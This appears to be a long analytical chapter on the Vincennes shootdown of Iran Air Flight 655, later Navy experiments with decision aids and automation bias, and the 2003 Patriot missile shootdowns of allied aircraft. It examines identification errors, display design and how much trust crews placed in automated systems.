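The code appeared once, or possibly twice. One operator queried the track again and got only Mode III. That result should have weakened the identification, but by then the display showed the F-14 label and people were repeating it aloud.

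### Two aircraft called 4474

Vincennes first sent the airliner's track to other ships over Link 11 as number 4474. Sides had detected the same aircraft and assigned it number 4131. The computer on Vincennes matched the two tracks and replaced its own number with the one from Sides, which is how the link is supposed to work.

About three minutes later, the British destroyer Manchester joined the link from outside the strait. It sent out the track of an American strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles southeast of Vincennes, under the airliner's old number, 4474. Anyone on Vincennes who still used that number for the airliner would now get the American jet's altitude and speed.

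Fogarty's timeline includes all of this, but he did not connect it with the reported descent. He ruled out a mix-up on the link because no two aircraft had carried the number 4131 at the same time. But the confusion may have come from a different number, 4474, which two aircraft had carried one after the other.

Rogers later argued that his crew had been reading the wrong aircraft's data. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis that drew on interviews with Rogers, compared the crew's recollections with the recorded data and found support for his argument. Roberts, who supervised the thesis, wrote in her summary of it that the other aircraft was an A-6 attack jet from the carrier Forrestal and that it was descending.

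Cox presents the explanation as established. In his account, Rogers asked what track 4474 was doing, and someone replied that it was descending at 450 knots, which correctly described the American jet, not Flight 655.

The speeds the crew remembered are good evidence for this theory. One operator called up 4474 for five seconds at about 06:52, and the tapes show that the jet was flying at 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the supposed F-14 at 445 and 450 knots, while the airliner's highest speed in the timeline is 385 knots.

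The timing is more of a problem. At that moment the jet was between 11,000 and 12,000 feet, well above the 7,800 feet that several of the crew remembered. The system dropped track 4474 40 seconds later, by about 06:53:45 at the latest. Fogarty found that the altitudes passed to the captain were correct until roughly that time. A query about 4474 might have produced a false answer a little earlier, but it is hard to see how a track no longer in the system could explain several reports of a descent in the last half minute. The captain or his adviser may have called up the number on his own display, but nobody could recover a record of those actions.

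### Expectation, mishearing and memory

Fogarty gave a psychological explanation for the mistaken reports that the aircraft was descending. Most of them came from the tactical information coordinator, the sailor who managed the tracks, whose display would have shown the aircraft climbing. He was worried that the officers would forget the aircraft while they fought the boats, so he used every gap on the voice circuit to update them, and by the end he was shouting.

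Navy medical advisers suggested "scenario fulfillment" to Fogarty as an explanation, meaning that a person convinced of a story may unconsciously distort new information to fit it. The coordinator had heard that the aircraft was an F-14, that it was heading for the ship, and that it would not answer. An attack would come next in that story, and an attacking aircraft might well descend.

Roberts takes the main objection from Rogers's memoir, *Storm Center*. A Navy medical team told Rogers that it was "highly implausible" for five or more people at different consoles to misread their displays in the same way. Five psychologists who testified to Congress in October 1988 blamed predictable failures of judgement under stress, but they had worked from the investigation's documents, while the medical team had met the crew.

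But the five could hear one another, and Crowe noted that it was unclear whether the others had reached the coordinator's conclusion independently. If one man shouted that the aircraft was descending, the rest may have remembered seeing it descend.

Fogarty also suggested a simpler possibility, that the coordinator called out distances and his listeners took them for heights. The aircraft was at about 11,000 feet when it was 15 miles away. If he next called "eleven", "ten" and "nine", meaning miles, a listener would hear a descent from 11,000 to 9,000 feet. Crist gives the reported rate of descent as 1,000 feet per mile, which is the rate this mistake would produce. But the coordinator testified that he had reported a falling height, so for this explanation to be right, he must have misread his display or misremembered what he said.

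At least one of the other figures was probably a real reading that an operator remembered as earlier than it was. He recalled seeing 7,800 feet when the aircraft was 6 miles away. The tapes show that Flight 655 did pass through that height at about that distance, but 33 seconds after the first missile hit, while it was falling into the sea.

These explanations are compatible. The range gate accounts for the F-14 report, the reused track number for the remembered speed, and a misheard distance or a confused memory for much of the reported descent. Expectation would explain why nobody noticed the inconsistencies. Dotterway gave less weight to stress than Fogarty did, and more to the lack of any check in the CIC on a mistake once someone had made it.

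### The displays

Rogers and his senior officers sat in front of four large screens, each about a metre across. The screens showed every track's position, course and speed, but not changes in altitude. To find an aircraft's altitude, an officer had to select its track and read a number from a small screen on his console. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, he had to remember that number and compare it with a later reading.

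Rogers seldom used that small screen, because he thought his operators were better at reading it. His air-defence adviser had the same information in front of him, and Crist wrote that a quick look would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. The adviser didn't look, and told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything" because he "reacted to people" he had worked with and trusted.

The map on the adviser's screen showed the airway from Bandar Abbas to Dubai as a single line, although the airway was 20 miles wide at that point. Flight 655 was 3 miles from the line, well inside the airway, but looked as if it had strayed. Rogers had seen other airliners keep close to the centre, so he took the distance as evidence that this aircraft was not an airliner.

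Crowe wrote that Aegis had performed as designed and that the Navy had never claimed it could identify types of aircraft. But he asked for changes after he and the Secretary of Defense watched a partial reconstruction at a training site. He thought a captain needed "some way of separating crucial information from other data". He wanted the vital data on the large screens so that officers would not have to keep looking back and forth, and he suggested marking a track as "ascending" or "descending". Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on those screens and a way to make the IFF gate follow a selected track. The Navy later studied the wider problem in experiments with decision aids.

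An "ascending" mark beside the F-14 label would have countered the error under most of its possible causes, whether a misheard distance, a false expectation or an answer about the wrong 4474. Everyone at the command table could have seen it, though it might still have failed if their attention was on the boats.

### The frigate that had the same data

Sides was exchanging tracks with Vincennes over Link 11. Commander David Carlson, the captain of Sides, saw that the supposed F-14 was climbing slowly and emitting no radar signals. He ordered his crew to lock a fire-control radar on it, which in his experience made Iranian fighters turn back. The aircraft kept flying straight. Airliners normally can't detect such a radar, so the lack of reaction fitted an airliner better than a fighter.

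Carlson told the people around him that the aircraft was not a threat. When he heard Rogers announce that he would shoot, Carlson was astonished and went over the evidence again. But Vincennes had Aegis and an intelligence team, so Carlson concluded, "He must know something I don't know," as he told the U.S. Naval Institute, and did not call Rogers.

By his own account, Carlson thought the aircraft was a harmless F-14, partly because it would not pass close to Sides, although Cox writes that he had judged it to be an airliner. Two of his sailors had read the civilian code and recognised a commercial flight. They said they told the tactical action officer, who did not remember being told. Carlson learned of their conclusion only after the missiles hit. He later accepted some responsibility for not pressing Rogers to look again.

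The data link had passed the track between the two ships within seconds, but it could not transmit Carlson's doubt, which he would have had to report by radio. He also trusted the better-equipped cruiser's identification because he assumed it was based on evidence he lacked, when it rested on one stray IFF reply.

### The captain's earlier choices

Carlson and other critics thought the trouble began well before Flight 655 took off. A month earlier, Rogers had taken Vincennes close to an Iranian frigate that was lawfully searching a merchant ship, and had ordered Sides to fall in behind it. The captain of Sides at the time protested that this would escalate the situation, and headquarters told Vincennes to back off. The crew of Sides began calling the cruiser "Robocruiser".

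The U.S. Naval Institute article makes a similar case about 3 July. The helicopter pilot testified that he had flown within 2 to 3 miles of the Iranian boats, despite orders to stay at least 4 miles away. Vincennes crossed into Iranian waters at about 06:40. Rogers received permission to fire at 06:41, after telling headquarters that the boats were closing on him. But Crowe told Congress in 1992 that the boats had turned towards the cruiser at 06:42, a minute after the permission. The Navy also omitted the entry into Iranian waters from the first version of Fogarty's report that it released.

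Rogers said he went north to bring the helicopter under the protection of his missiles, but according to the article, the helicopter could fly three times as fast as the ship could sail and was already within missile range. Fogarty, however, found that witnesses on both American ships had reported small-arms fire, and concluded that Rogers had applied the rules of engagement correctly.

Rogers's choices about where to take the ship affected how much time he had. Crowe attributed the short warning to geography, because a ship so close to an airfield loses much of the benefit of a long-range radar. According to Cox, Rogers had moved 50 miles from his assigned station earlier that morning. The squadron commander ordered him back, but he then turned north again. An airliner at 380 knots needs about eight minutes to fly 50 nautical miles, more than twice the 3 minutes 40 seconds he had.

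The captain's critics can therefore explain much of the time pressure, but not the false reports, which a crew might also have made in waters where its ship had a right to be.

### Whether correct reports would have stopped the shot

Crowe thought they probably would not. Without the F-14 report, he argued, the aircraft would still have been an assumed enemy approaching from a military airfield and ignoring warnings, and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. He added that an attacker could use a civilian code as a disguise, and that at 13,000 feet the aircraft was still low enough to attack. Given what Rogers believed, Crowe wrote, "there was no other prudent or responsible course". He placed the main blame on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight.

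Crist also supported the decision, but he thought the adviser's last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty thought Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the data from his combat system.

The traffic at Bandar Abbas allows a rough comparison of these views. Fogarty lists ten civilian departures for that day under six flight numbers, so some may have been stops on one journey. F-14s had flown about one patrol a day in the previous week, and in early June there were nearly two fighter patrols a day. On these figures alone, perhaps one departure in three or four was military. If destroying an airliner is as bad as losing the ship, then under the earlier threshold formula the ship should fire only when the chance of an attack is above 50 per cent.

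The gunfight raised the chance that the aircraft was hostile, because Iranian fighters had taken off during a battle in April. Unanswered warnings raised it very little, since airliners seldom answered them. If the aircraft had really been sending an F-14 code and descending, the chance would probably have been well above 50 per cent, whereas a steady climb with a civilian code would have lowered it. Crowe is right that the true data left some doubt, but he relies heavily on the "assumed enemy" label, which came from a rule that applied to every airliner leaving Iran. Crist ordered his staff to correct the rule.

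### A human decision with accurate data

People, not software, chose this target. The identification rule that Fogarty found active on Vincennes would have marked a track as an assumed enemy only if it flew faster than 1,150 knots, three times the airliner's speed. Rogers had the authority to fire, consulted his superior, ordered warnings, waited past his own deadline and turned the key himself. He therefore exercised human control, if that means a person consciously decides to use a weapon.

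But he made that decision in the mistaken belief that the aircraft was a descending F-14. Headquarters in Bahrain could not correct him because it had no usable live data of its own and relied on reports from Vincennes. Its approval therefore gave the decision more authority without adding any new information about the aircraft.

Aegis enforced its firing procedure. It rejected more than 20 requests from an operator to assign a radar to the target because the officer responsible for air defence had not completed the authorization. It also rejected that officer's repeated attempts to engage without first selecting a weapon. But Aegis accepted an F-14 label on a track whose only IFF reply was an airliner's. A program could have compared the label with the reply and put a question mark beside the label without any new sensor.

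Whether a fully automatic system would have spared the airliner depends on its rule for firing. It would have held fire if the rule required the aircraft to be descending or transmitting a military transponder code. If the rule covered any unidentified aircraft that approached from Iran and did not answer warnings, the system would have shot the airliner down, probably at 20 miles.

Crowe wrote that a captain in battle cannot double-check every report. That is fair to Rogers, who had boats ahead of him and a jammed gun. His adviser was best placed to check this report, but Rogers had also assigned the adviser to speak for the ship on the radio to headquarters, and had put a less experienced officer in the post that would normally have provided a second check.

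## Experiments with decision aids for officers under time pressure

After Vincennes shot down Flight 655, the US Navy started the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme, which ran through the 1990s. Its researchers put experienced officers into a simulated CIC, recorded their mistakes, and built and tested a decision aid to prevent them. With the aid, officers recognised the important contacts sooner and were more likely to defend the ship in time. But the main experiment only compared officers with and without the aid. It did not test a deliberately wrong aid, so it gives little evidence about whether an officer would notice bad advice.

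### A simulated Persian Gulf

*Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins and Kowalski, 1993) describes the laboratory, where six networked personal computers stood in for the consoles of an Aegis cruiser and another machine ran the scenario. The scenario was set in the Persian Gulf, where a crew might have 120 to 180 ordinary ships and aircraft around it at once. Countries that began as friendly had reasons to change sides, and several of them used the same Western equipment, so the crew could not tell an aircraft's nationality from its type.

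In each scenario, one or more aircraft of uncertain origin approached, did not answer warnings, and eventually flew away, as happens in many real encounters where a pilot only wants to harass or observe a ship. Because no outcome could prove a team right or wrong, the researchers judged the steps each team took, such as whether it used all its sources and tried to make the pilot reveal his intentions. For example, a team could turn the ship to see whether the aircraft turned to follow it, but only one team tried this.

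Over ten pilot sessions, observers counted 148 errors. In 33 cases a team lost its grasp of the overall situation, and in 21 nobody acted on something a team member had reported. In one scenario, people repeatedly gave the track number of a neutral aircraft when they meant an aircraft they had declared hostile. The supporting teams also varied so much in quality that this affected how well the captain did. For the next experiment, the researchers filled four of the six posts with Navy personnel who worked for them.

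### Errors with the ordinary displays

Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, measured how well officers performed without any new aid. They tested six pairs of active-duty officers, each a captain and a tactical action officer. After about an hour and a half of preparation, each pair worked through four scenarios of roughly 25 minutes, each with 11 to 14 contacts that needed attention.

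The researchers counted an error as serious if it could lead to deaths or significant political embarrassment. The average number of serious errors across the six pairs and four scenarios was 14, with a range of 9 to 22. On average, the officers took only half of the actions that the rules of engagement required.

Most of the errors were omissions, such as taking no defensive action when an aircraft had come close enough to fire. Others came from losing track of the situation. Of these, 29 per cent were mistaken warnings, often to aircraft still inside their own country's airspace, and 3 per cent were mistaken engagements. The only two mistaken engagements were against Mirage F-1 jets, which the researchers did not claim were harmless. The officers engaged one jet without establishing its identity and the other without warning it first.

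The scenarios were meant to overload people, so the error rate can't be taken as typical of a normal watch. These officers knew the rules, and Hutchins and colleagues attributed many of their failures to the limits of memory and attention. As on Vincennes, an officer had to remember an aircraft's earlier height to know whether it was climbing or diving, and he might have looked at three or four others in the past minute.

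### The TADMUS decision aid

The aid was an extra display for the captain and the tactical action officer. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison described its six parts in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*.

| Part of the aid | What it displayed |
|---|---|
| Track summary | Current height, speed, course and distance, with the aid's own assessment of threat or non-threat |
| Track history | A graph of the aircraft's past movements, with the range of its weapons and the ship's |
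| Response manager | Planned actions, the earliest and latest useful time for each, and whether the crew had done them |
| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against the assessment, and the assumptions needed to accept it |
| Comparison to normal values | Coloured squares showing which measurements fitted a typical threat |
| Priority list and alerts | The contacts in order of urgency, with the latest alert for each |

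The track history would have shown Flight 655's climb as a line, which an officer could have read without remembering any numbers. A later version also had an arrow showing whether altitude was rising or falling, similar to the mark Admiral Crowe had suggested after the shootdown.

The designers wanted to leave as much of the decision as possible to the officers. Earlier users had asked to see the raw data before deciding to fire, and the aid let officers call it up. But labelling an aircraft a threat, or putting it at the top of a list, is already a judgement. An officer who works down the list may never reach an aircraft that the software has wrongly placed near the bottom.

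### The test with eight teams

*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports the main evaluation. Eight expert teams each completed four scenarios, two with the ordinary displays alone and two with the aid as well, for a total of 32 runs. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition. At set times they asked the officers which tracks mattered most, then compared the answers with those of five independent experts.

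| Measure | Difference when the team had the aid |
|---|---|
| Important contacts named early and midway through a scenario | Significantly more |
| Important contacts named late in a scenario | None |
| Timely defensive actions against imminent threats | Significantly more |
| Warnings given, and radar locks on suspicious aircraft | None |
| Sensor data exchanged by voice | Significantly less |
| Share of conversation about the important contacts | Slightly more, but not significant |

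The lack of a difference late in the scenario makes sense, because by then a threatening aircraft may be obvious on any display. If so, the aid mainly saved time, which is still valuable to a crew under time pressure.

The result for warnings and radar locks is harder to interpret. Some of the naval experts argued that these actions can provoke a pilot, and that officers who understood the situation better might reasonably hold back. That may be true, but the researchers had listed both actions among those the rules required. If an increase would have counted as success, the lack of one should count at least slightly against the aid.

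Observers noted every minute where the officers were looking, and on average the officers were attending to the aid 66 per cent of the time. They spent less time asking each other about an aircraft's height, speed or radar emissions. They also tended to refer to tracks more precisely, and their teams asked more often which track an unclear order referred to. This last difference wasn't statistically significant, but asking would help with the track-number confusion seen in the pilot sessions.

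Eight teams is a small sample, and the statistics for some of the communication results appear to treat the data as 16 independent pairs, although two results from the same team are likely to be similar. The evidence is therefore somewhat weaker than the reported significance suggests. Morrison and colleagues also lacked the resources to test each part of the aid separately, so the gains may have come mostly from the simple graphs and lists rather than from the program's assessments.

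The officers liked the aid and rated its usefulness at 5.97 out of 7. Schmorrow (1998), in *A Benchmark Usability Study of the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, tested the revised version against three goals. The aid met the goal for user satisfaction, and all the participants said they had enjoyed working with it, but it missed the goals for ease of use and for completing 90 per cent of the tasks successfully.

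### Showing the evidence or recommending an action

Designers of such aids have to choose between status displays, which show an officer what is known about an aircraft, and command displays, which show what action to take. A status display might show that an aircraft is climbing, inside an airway and sending a civilian code. A command display might just read "engage" or "hold fire".

A recommendation is quicker to read than a status display, and if it is right, it may be all the officer needs. To check it, though, he has to work backwards from the recommended action to the facts behind it. Hutchins and colleagues thought that anyone deciding whether to fire would want to go through the reasons anyway, and they cited research by Andre and Wickens in which people with status displays understood the state of a system more accurately.

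The aid recommended actions as well as displaying status. For example, its response manager prompted officers to launch decoys, but also showed that the aircraft had come within the distance at which decoys would work. This is a sensible compromise for routine steps, where an unnecessary reminder does little harm. It is less reassuring for the decision to fire, because an airliner can also come within range.

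The choice between displaying a recommendation and displaying evidence also affects who gets the blame. If an officer rejects a recommendation to fire and his ship is hit, investigators will ask why he ignored it. If he follows a wrong recommendation, he can say that he relied on equipment the Navy gave him. Both possibilities give him a reason to agree with the aid. With a display of evidence he has less of an excuse, since the record will show that "climbing" was on the screen, but blaming him for missing it seems fair only if he had time to read it.

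### Experiments on automation bias

To measure automation bias, an experimenter needs an aid that is sometimes wrong. Crocoll and Coury used one in a simulated air-defence task in *Status or Recommendation* (1990). The aid's mistakes hurt performance more among people who had only a recommendation than among people who had only information about the target. When the aid was reliable, the type of display made little difference. A navy that tests an aid only when it works correctly may therefore conclude that either design is adequate.

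Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, studied a similar problem with Tomahawk cruise missiles that a controller can redirect in flight. A missile low on fuel can force a quick choice, much as an approaching aircraft does. In her simulation, a map showed the missiles and targets, a time bar showed when each missile would hit or run out of fuel, and another part of the display helped the controller choose a new target and answer messages. Cummings has argued against high levels of automation for command tasks in which conditions change and the software cannot be perfectly reliable, partly because people come to accept its answers without looking for contrary evidence.

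Horowitz and Kahn tested a much larger and less expert group in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little more were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most.

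This result is a reason to doubt that a short course on AI will make officers more careful, since it might move them from distrust to overconfidence. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey, with no crew and no missile approaching, and a trained officer might behave quite differently. The result is better evidence of how attitudes vary with knowledge than of how often a warship's crew would accept a false alarm.

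### A land experiment and trials on British ships

*A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Trade-Offs in Human-Autonomy Teams* (Mullins and Fiore, 2025) reports an experiment with 28 US Army soldiers, in two teams of 14, in simulated land vehicles. Each team carried out ten missions over five days, half of them with a system that suggested when to switch tasks or start a planned manoeuvre.

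The study used a score that combined the team's performance with how hard each soldier felt he was working. The score rises when performance improves or the work feels easier, and it was about half a standard deviation higher with the aid. The team whose members knew each other less well gained more, going from −0.70 to 0.00, while the other went from −0.27 to −0.07. With only two teams, it is uncertain whether familiarity was the reason.

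In one of the statistical models, commanders gained much less than drivers and gunners, but the final model did not confirm a difference between roles. This possible difference is worth testing on a ship, where an aid could ease the work of the people who track aircraft without making the captain's decision any easier.

In applying these results to a warship, the measure of performance is a bigger problem than the sample. Mullins and Fiore measured performance by the time a team took to finish its mission. A crew that stopped checking identities would also finish sooner and so look more efficient, even though it would be more likely to hit the wrong aircraft.

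The Royal Navy tried two AI programs, Startle and Sycoiea, on the destroyer Dragon and the frigate Lancaster during a 2021 missile-defence exercise off Scotland. Startle monitors the air picture and gives sailors alerts and recommendations. Sycoiea assesses threats and advises which weapon to use. The Navy said the programs could be faster than an experienced operator, and a sailor aboard Lancaster reported identifying missiles more quickly than usual.

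That is encouraging about speed, but the Navy's announcement did not include how many harmless aircraft the aids flagged or how often the crews accepted those alarms. An outsider would need both figures to judge the aids. An exercise is also an unusually favourable test, because the crew knows missiles are coming.

### One hostile track in a thousand

As in the earlier example of one attacker among a thousand aircraft, even an accurate aid raises mostly false alarms when hostile tracks are rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 tracks are hostile, and an aid correctly classifies 99 per cent of both hostile and harmless tracks. It would flag 99 hostile tracks and 999 harmless ones, so only about 9 per cent of its 1,098 alarms would be true.

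An officer who hears that the aid is 99 per cent accurate may easily take this to mean that an alarm is 99 per cent likely to be right. The alarms are still useful, because they picked out about one track in 91 for a closer look and missed only one of the 100 hostile tracks.

More evidence can change the figure a great deal. The rule is easiest to state in odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if hostile / chance of it if harmless)

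The odds that a track is hostile start at 1 to 999. An alarm is 99 times as likely from a hostile track as from a harmless one, so it raises the odds to 99 to 999, or roughly 1 to 10. The table shows how the odds change when the officer learns one more fact. The percentages for the radio and the climb are invented.

| What the officer has besides the alarm | Chance that the track is hostile |
|---|---|
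| Nothing | 9% |
| An alarm from a second aid, equally accurate, with independent errors | 91% |
| An alarm from a second aid that repeats half of the first aid's false alarms | 16% |
| An alarm from a second aid that always agrees because it uses the same data | 9% |
| No answer by radio, if 90% of hostile and 50% of harmless aircraft stay silent | 15% |
| A steady climb, if 10% of hostile and 60% of harmless aircraft would be climbing | 2% |

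If a second aid with independent errors also sounds the alarm, the chance that the alarm is real rises from 9 to 91 per cent. If both aids read the same faulty track, the second alarm adds no information, even if it makes the officer more confident. If the second aid repeats only half of the first one's false alarms, the chance rises to just 16 per cent.

Another ship's display is a weak check if both ships share their measurements, as they do with CEC. An aid that explains its alarm by listing the aircraft's speed, course and distance also provides a weak check, because all three come from one track and a fault in that track may make them all wrong.

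Whether an alarm justifies firing also depends on how many tracks are hostile. If firing on a harmless track is as bad as failing to fire on a hostile one, the threshold for firing is a 50 per cent chance that the track is hostile. An alarm from this aid meets that threshold only when more than one track in 100 is hostile. During a large raid, with one track in ten hostile, an alarm would be right 92 per cent of the time. A crew that learned to trust the aid in a missile exercise, where many tracks are hostile, would trust it far too much on a quiet patrol among airliners.

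On patrol, by contrast, the crew would find that ten out of eleven alarms are false and might begin to ignore them. With 150 harmless contacts around the ship, the aid would wrongly flag one or two on average each time it assessed them all.

All of this assumes that the aid is 99 per cent accurate. Its developers would have measured that figure on particular aircraft in particular conditions, and an enemy would try to create different conditions.

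### Training, explanations and a confirmation button

Common proposals for reducing automation bias include better training, an explanation with every recommendation, and a button that a person must press before the system fires. Each can help, but they need different amounts of time, which matters when a crew may have only seconds.

The last TADMUS experiment tested training together with the aid. *Application of Cognitive Load Theory to Developing a Measure of Team Decision* (Johnston, Fiore and colleagues, 2002) describes a study of 96 officers in 16 teams of six. Eight teams received training and the aid, and eight used the ordinary displays. The raters did not know which teams were in which group, which reduced the risk of biased scoring. However, the researchers could not assign teams at random, so the groups may have differed from the start.

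Johnston and colleagues reported that the combination of the aid and training improved decisions. A later analysis, summarised by Mullins and Fiore, found that the teams with the aid also did better relative to their workload, though some roles benefited more than others. This comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the training. In 1998 the researchers had also run five teams with the aid alone, mainly to refine the procedure, but they still could not separate the two effects because no group had only the training.

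In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith planned two and a half hours of training on decision-making, half an hour on teamwork and two and a half hours of practice with the aid. They left out stress management because they estimated that all the training developed under TADMUS would take about 12½ hours, too long for the officers' schedule.

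Some of the practice dealt with a conflict in the rules. Officers had to check that an approaching aircraft had left its own country's airspace before they warned it, but in the Gulf a hostile aircraft might be close enough to fire before it left that airspace. The teams replayed scenarios on the aid, paused at such moments and planned what they would do next time. Training probably helps most with these conflicts, because the officers do the slow thinking beforehand, but it helps less with situations that nobody thought to practise.

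Officers have to read an aid's explanations during the event. In the eight-team test, they looked most often at the top half of the aid, which held the track summary, the graph and the planned responses. The lower half listed the evidence for and against. The officers rated this list highly for ambiguous cases and thought it would help prevent attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft, but mainly when they had time to use it.

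In the earlier time budget, a crew had 45 seconds for judgement against a missile flying at 300 metres per second. If four contacts need attention, the crew has about 11 seconds for each. An officer can read an altitude arrow in that time, but he may not finish reading a list of evidence, doubts and assumptions. Without a picket's data, the crew had no time for judgement against a missile flying at 900 metres per second, so even a good explanation would be useless.

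Pressing a confirmation button takes perhaps a second, so there is almost always time for it. Its value depends on what the officer does before pressing it. For the 1,098 alarms in the example above, suppose that an officer who checks an alarm properly, with independent information, judges it correctly 95 per cent of the time. If he checks every alarm, he confirms 94 of the 99 hostile tracks and 50 of the 999 harmless ones. If he has time to check only one in five and confirms the rest without checking, he confirms 98 hostile tracks and 809 harmless ones.

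All 809 of those shots would have a human confirmation on record. The careful officer would make far fewer mistakes of this kind, but he would also wrongly dismiss five hostile tracks. In a real attack, some of his checks would take longer than the missile's flight.

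## The Patriot shootdowns of allied aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot is a land system, but its crews have the same task as a warship's air-defence team, and often no more time to do it. The Army also ran Patriot more automatically than the Navy usually ran Aegis. The crew of Vincennes misreported an airliner that their combat system had tracked accurately, whereas in both Patriot shootdowns the software displayed a missile that did not exist and the crew believed it was real.

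### How automatic firing became normal

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station, where two soldiers sit at screens. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. An operator has to authorize each engagement in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. He recounted in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that one of the contractor's engineers told him the logic for automatic mode came from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly and mistakes are much more likely. Early studies found the logic too brittle to use against aircraft, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic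 mode.

During the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic engagement because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a crew to work through each step by hand. The Army was proud of the results and kept the setting after the war. An Army manual from 2002, which Kahn and colleagues cite, made automatic engagement the default.

In 2003 Patriot's job was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, but batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions.

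### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March (22 March in British documents, which use GMT), two Tornados were returning from Iraq to their base in Kuwait. The second aircraft was at about 17,900 feet and had just begun its descent. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the board of inquiry's findings.

A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The system queried the track by IFF and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and it fired, instantly killing the pilot and navigator of an allied aircraft.

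The Patriot software distinguished missiles from aircraft by flight profile and other signs, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a jet descending towards its base met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software and military accidents, reports that testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but that nobody had corrected the fault or included it in operator training.

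The Tornado's IFF had passed a check on the ground, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times. But the board found no firm evidence that the IFF answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The crew would have needed to know the IFF was broken to use the procedure for returning without it.

The battery could query Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, but it had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler form that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though if the power failure disabled the whole transponder, the aircraft would not have answered a Mode 1 query either.

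The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The board thought that with this picture the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working. It also found that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the software to reclassify the track.

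US Central Command's investigation put more weight on the aircraft's transponder failure, which it blamed for the misidentification. It found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent (DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004)). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed the rules themselves among the causes.

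### An F-16 fires on a Patriot radar

The next day, 24 March, an American F-16 fired a real anti-radiation missile at a Patriot battery about 30 miles south of Najaf after the battery's radar locked on to the jet. The missile damaged the radar (Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*, citing Central Command). Nobody was hurt, and an American official explained that the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery (Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003)).

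The Defense Science Board confirmed the incident and wrote that the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one. *Machine Failing* adds that pilots already feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often. The Tornado's loss must have added to that fear, although no public finding establishes what this pilot was thinking.

### The F/A-18

Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy pilot from the carrier Kitty Hawk, listed Patriot missiles among his main worries in his last e-mail home (UPI (2003)). On 2 April he was flying back from a mission near Karbala with another F/A-18.

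The Washington Post reported Central Command's findings in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery reported White's aircraft to the battalion command centre as an Iraqi missile, and the centre designated the track a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also detected a missile and concluded that it was being targeted. The matching reports left everyone "increasingly confident". The centre then ordered the launch of two missiles, and White was killed.

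Hawley describes the last step differently. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that somebody would take a second look before anything fired. The officer directing the battle at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either didn't know or had forgotten, and the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready.

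The two versions may describe the same order, since in automatic mode that order had the effect of an order to launch. The safeguard that commanders added after the first shootdown failed in the second because it worked only if the person releasing the launchers remembered what the software would do next.

Accounts also differ on what the radars had detected. Central Command concluded that the operators mistook the jet for a missile. According to Hawley, there was no missile, and electromagnetic interference had produced a false track. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near the predicted meeting point and found the F/A-18. *Machine Failing* offers a way to reconcile these accounts by explaining that when Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create a false ballistic missile track, which soldiers called a ghost.

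If that is what happened, the second battery's report was very poor confirmation, because the false track arose partly from two radars tracking the same aircraft.

Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, gives the fullest description of what the soldiers could see. He was a Dallas television reporter who had travelled with the battalion but left before the shootdown, so he relied on unnamed sources. They told him that the screen in Echo Battery displayed a missile symbol, a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery's own position. Operators could press a tab to see whether the track was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone pressed it. On Vincennes, too, an officer had to call up a number on a second display to find the mistake. In the Patriot case, the speed reading might not have helped, because a ghost track could have had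 a missile's speed.

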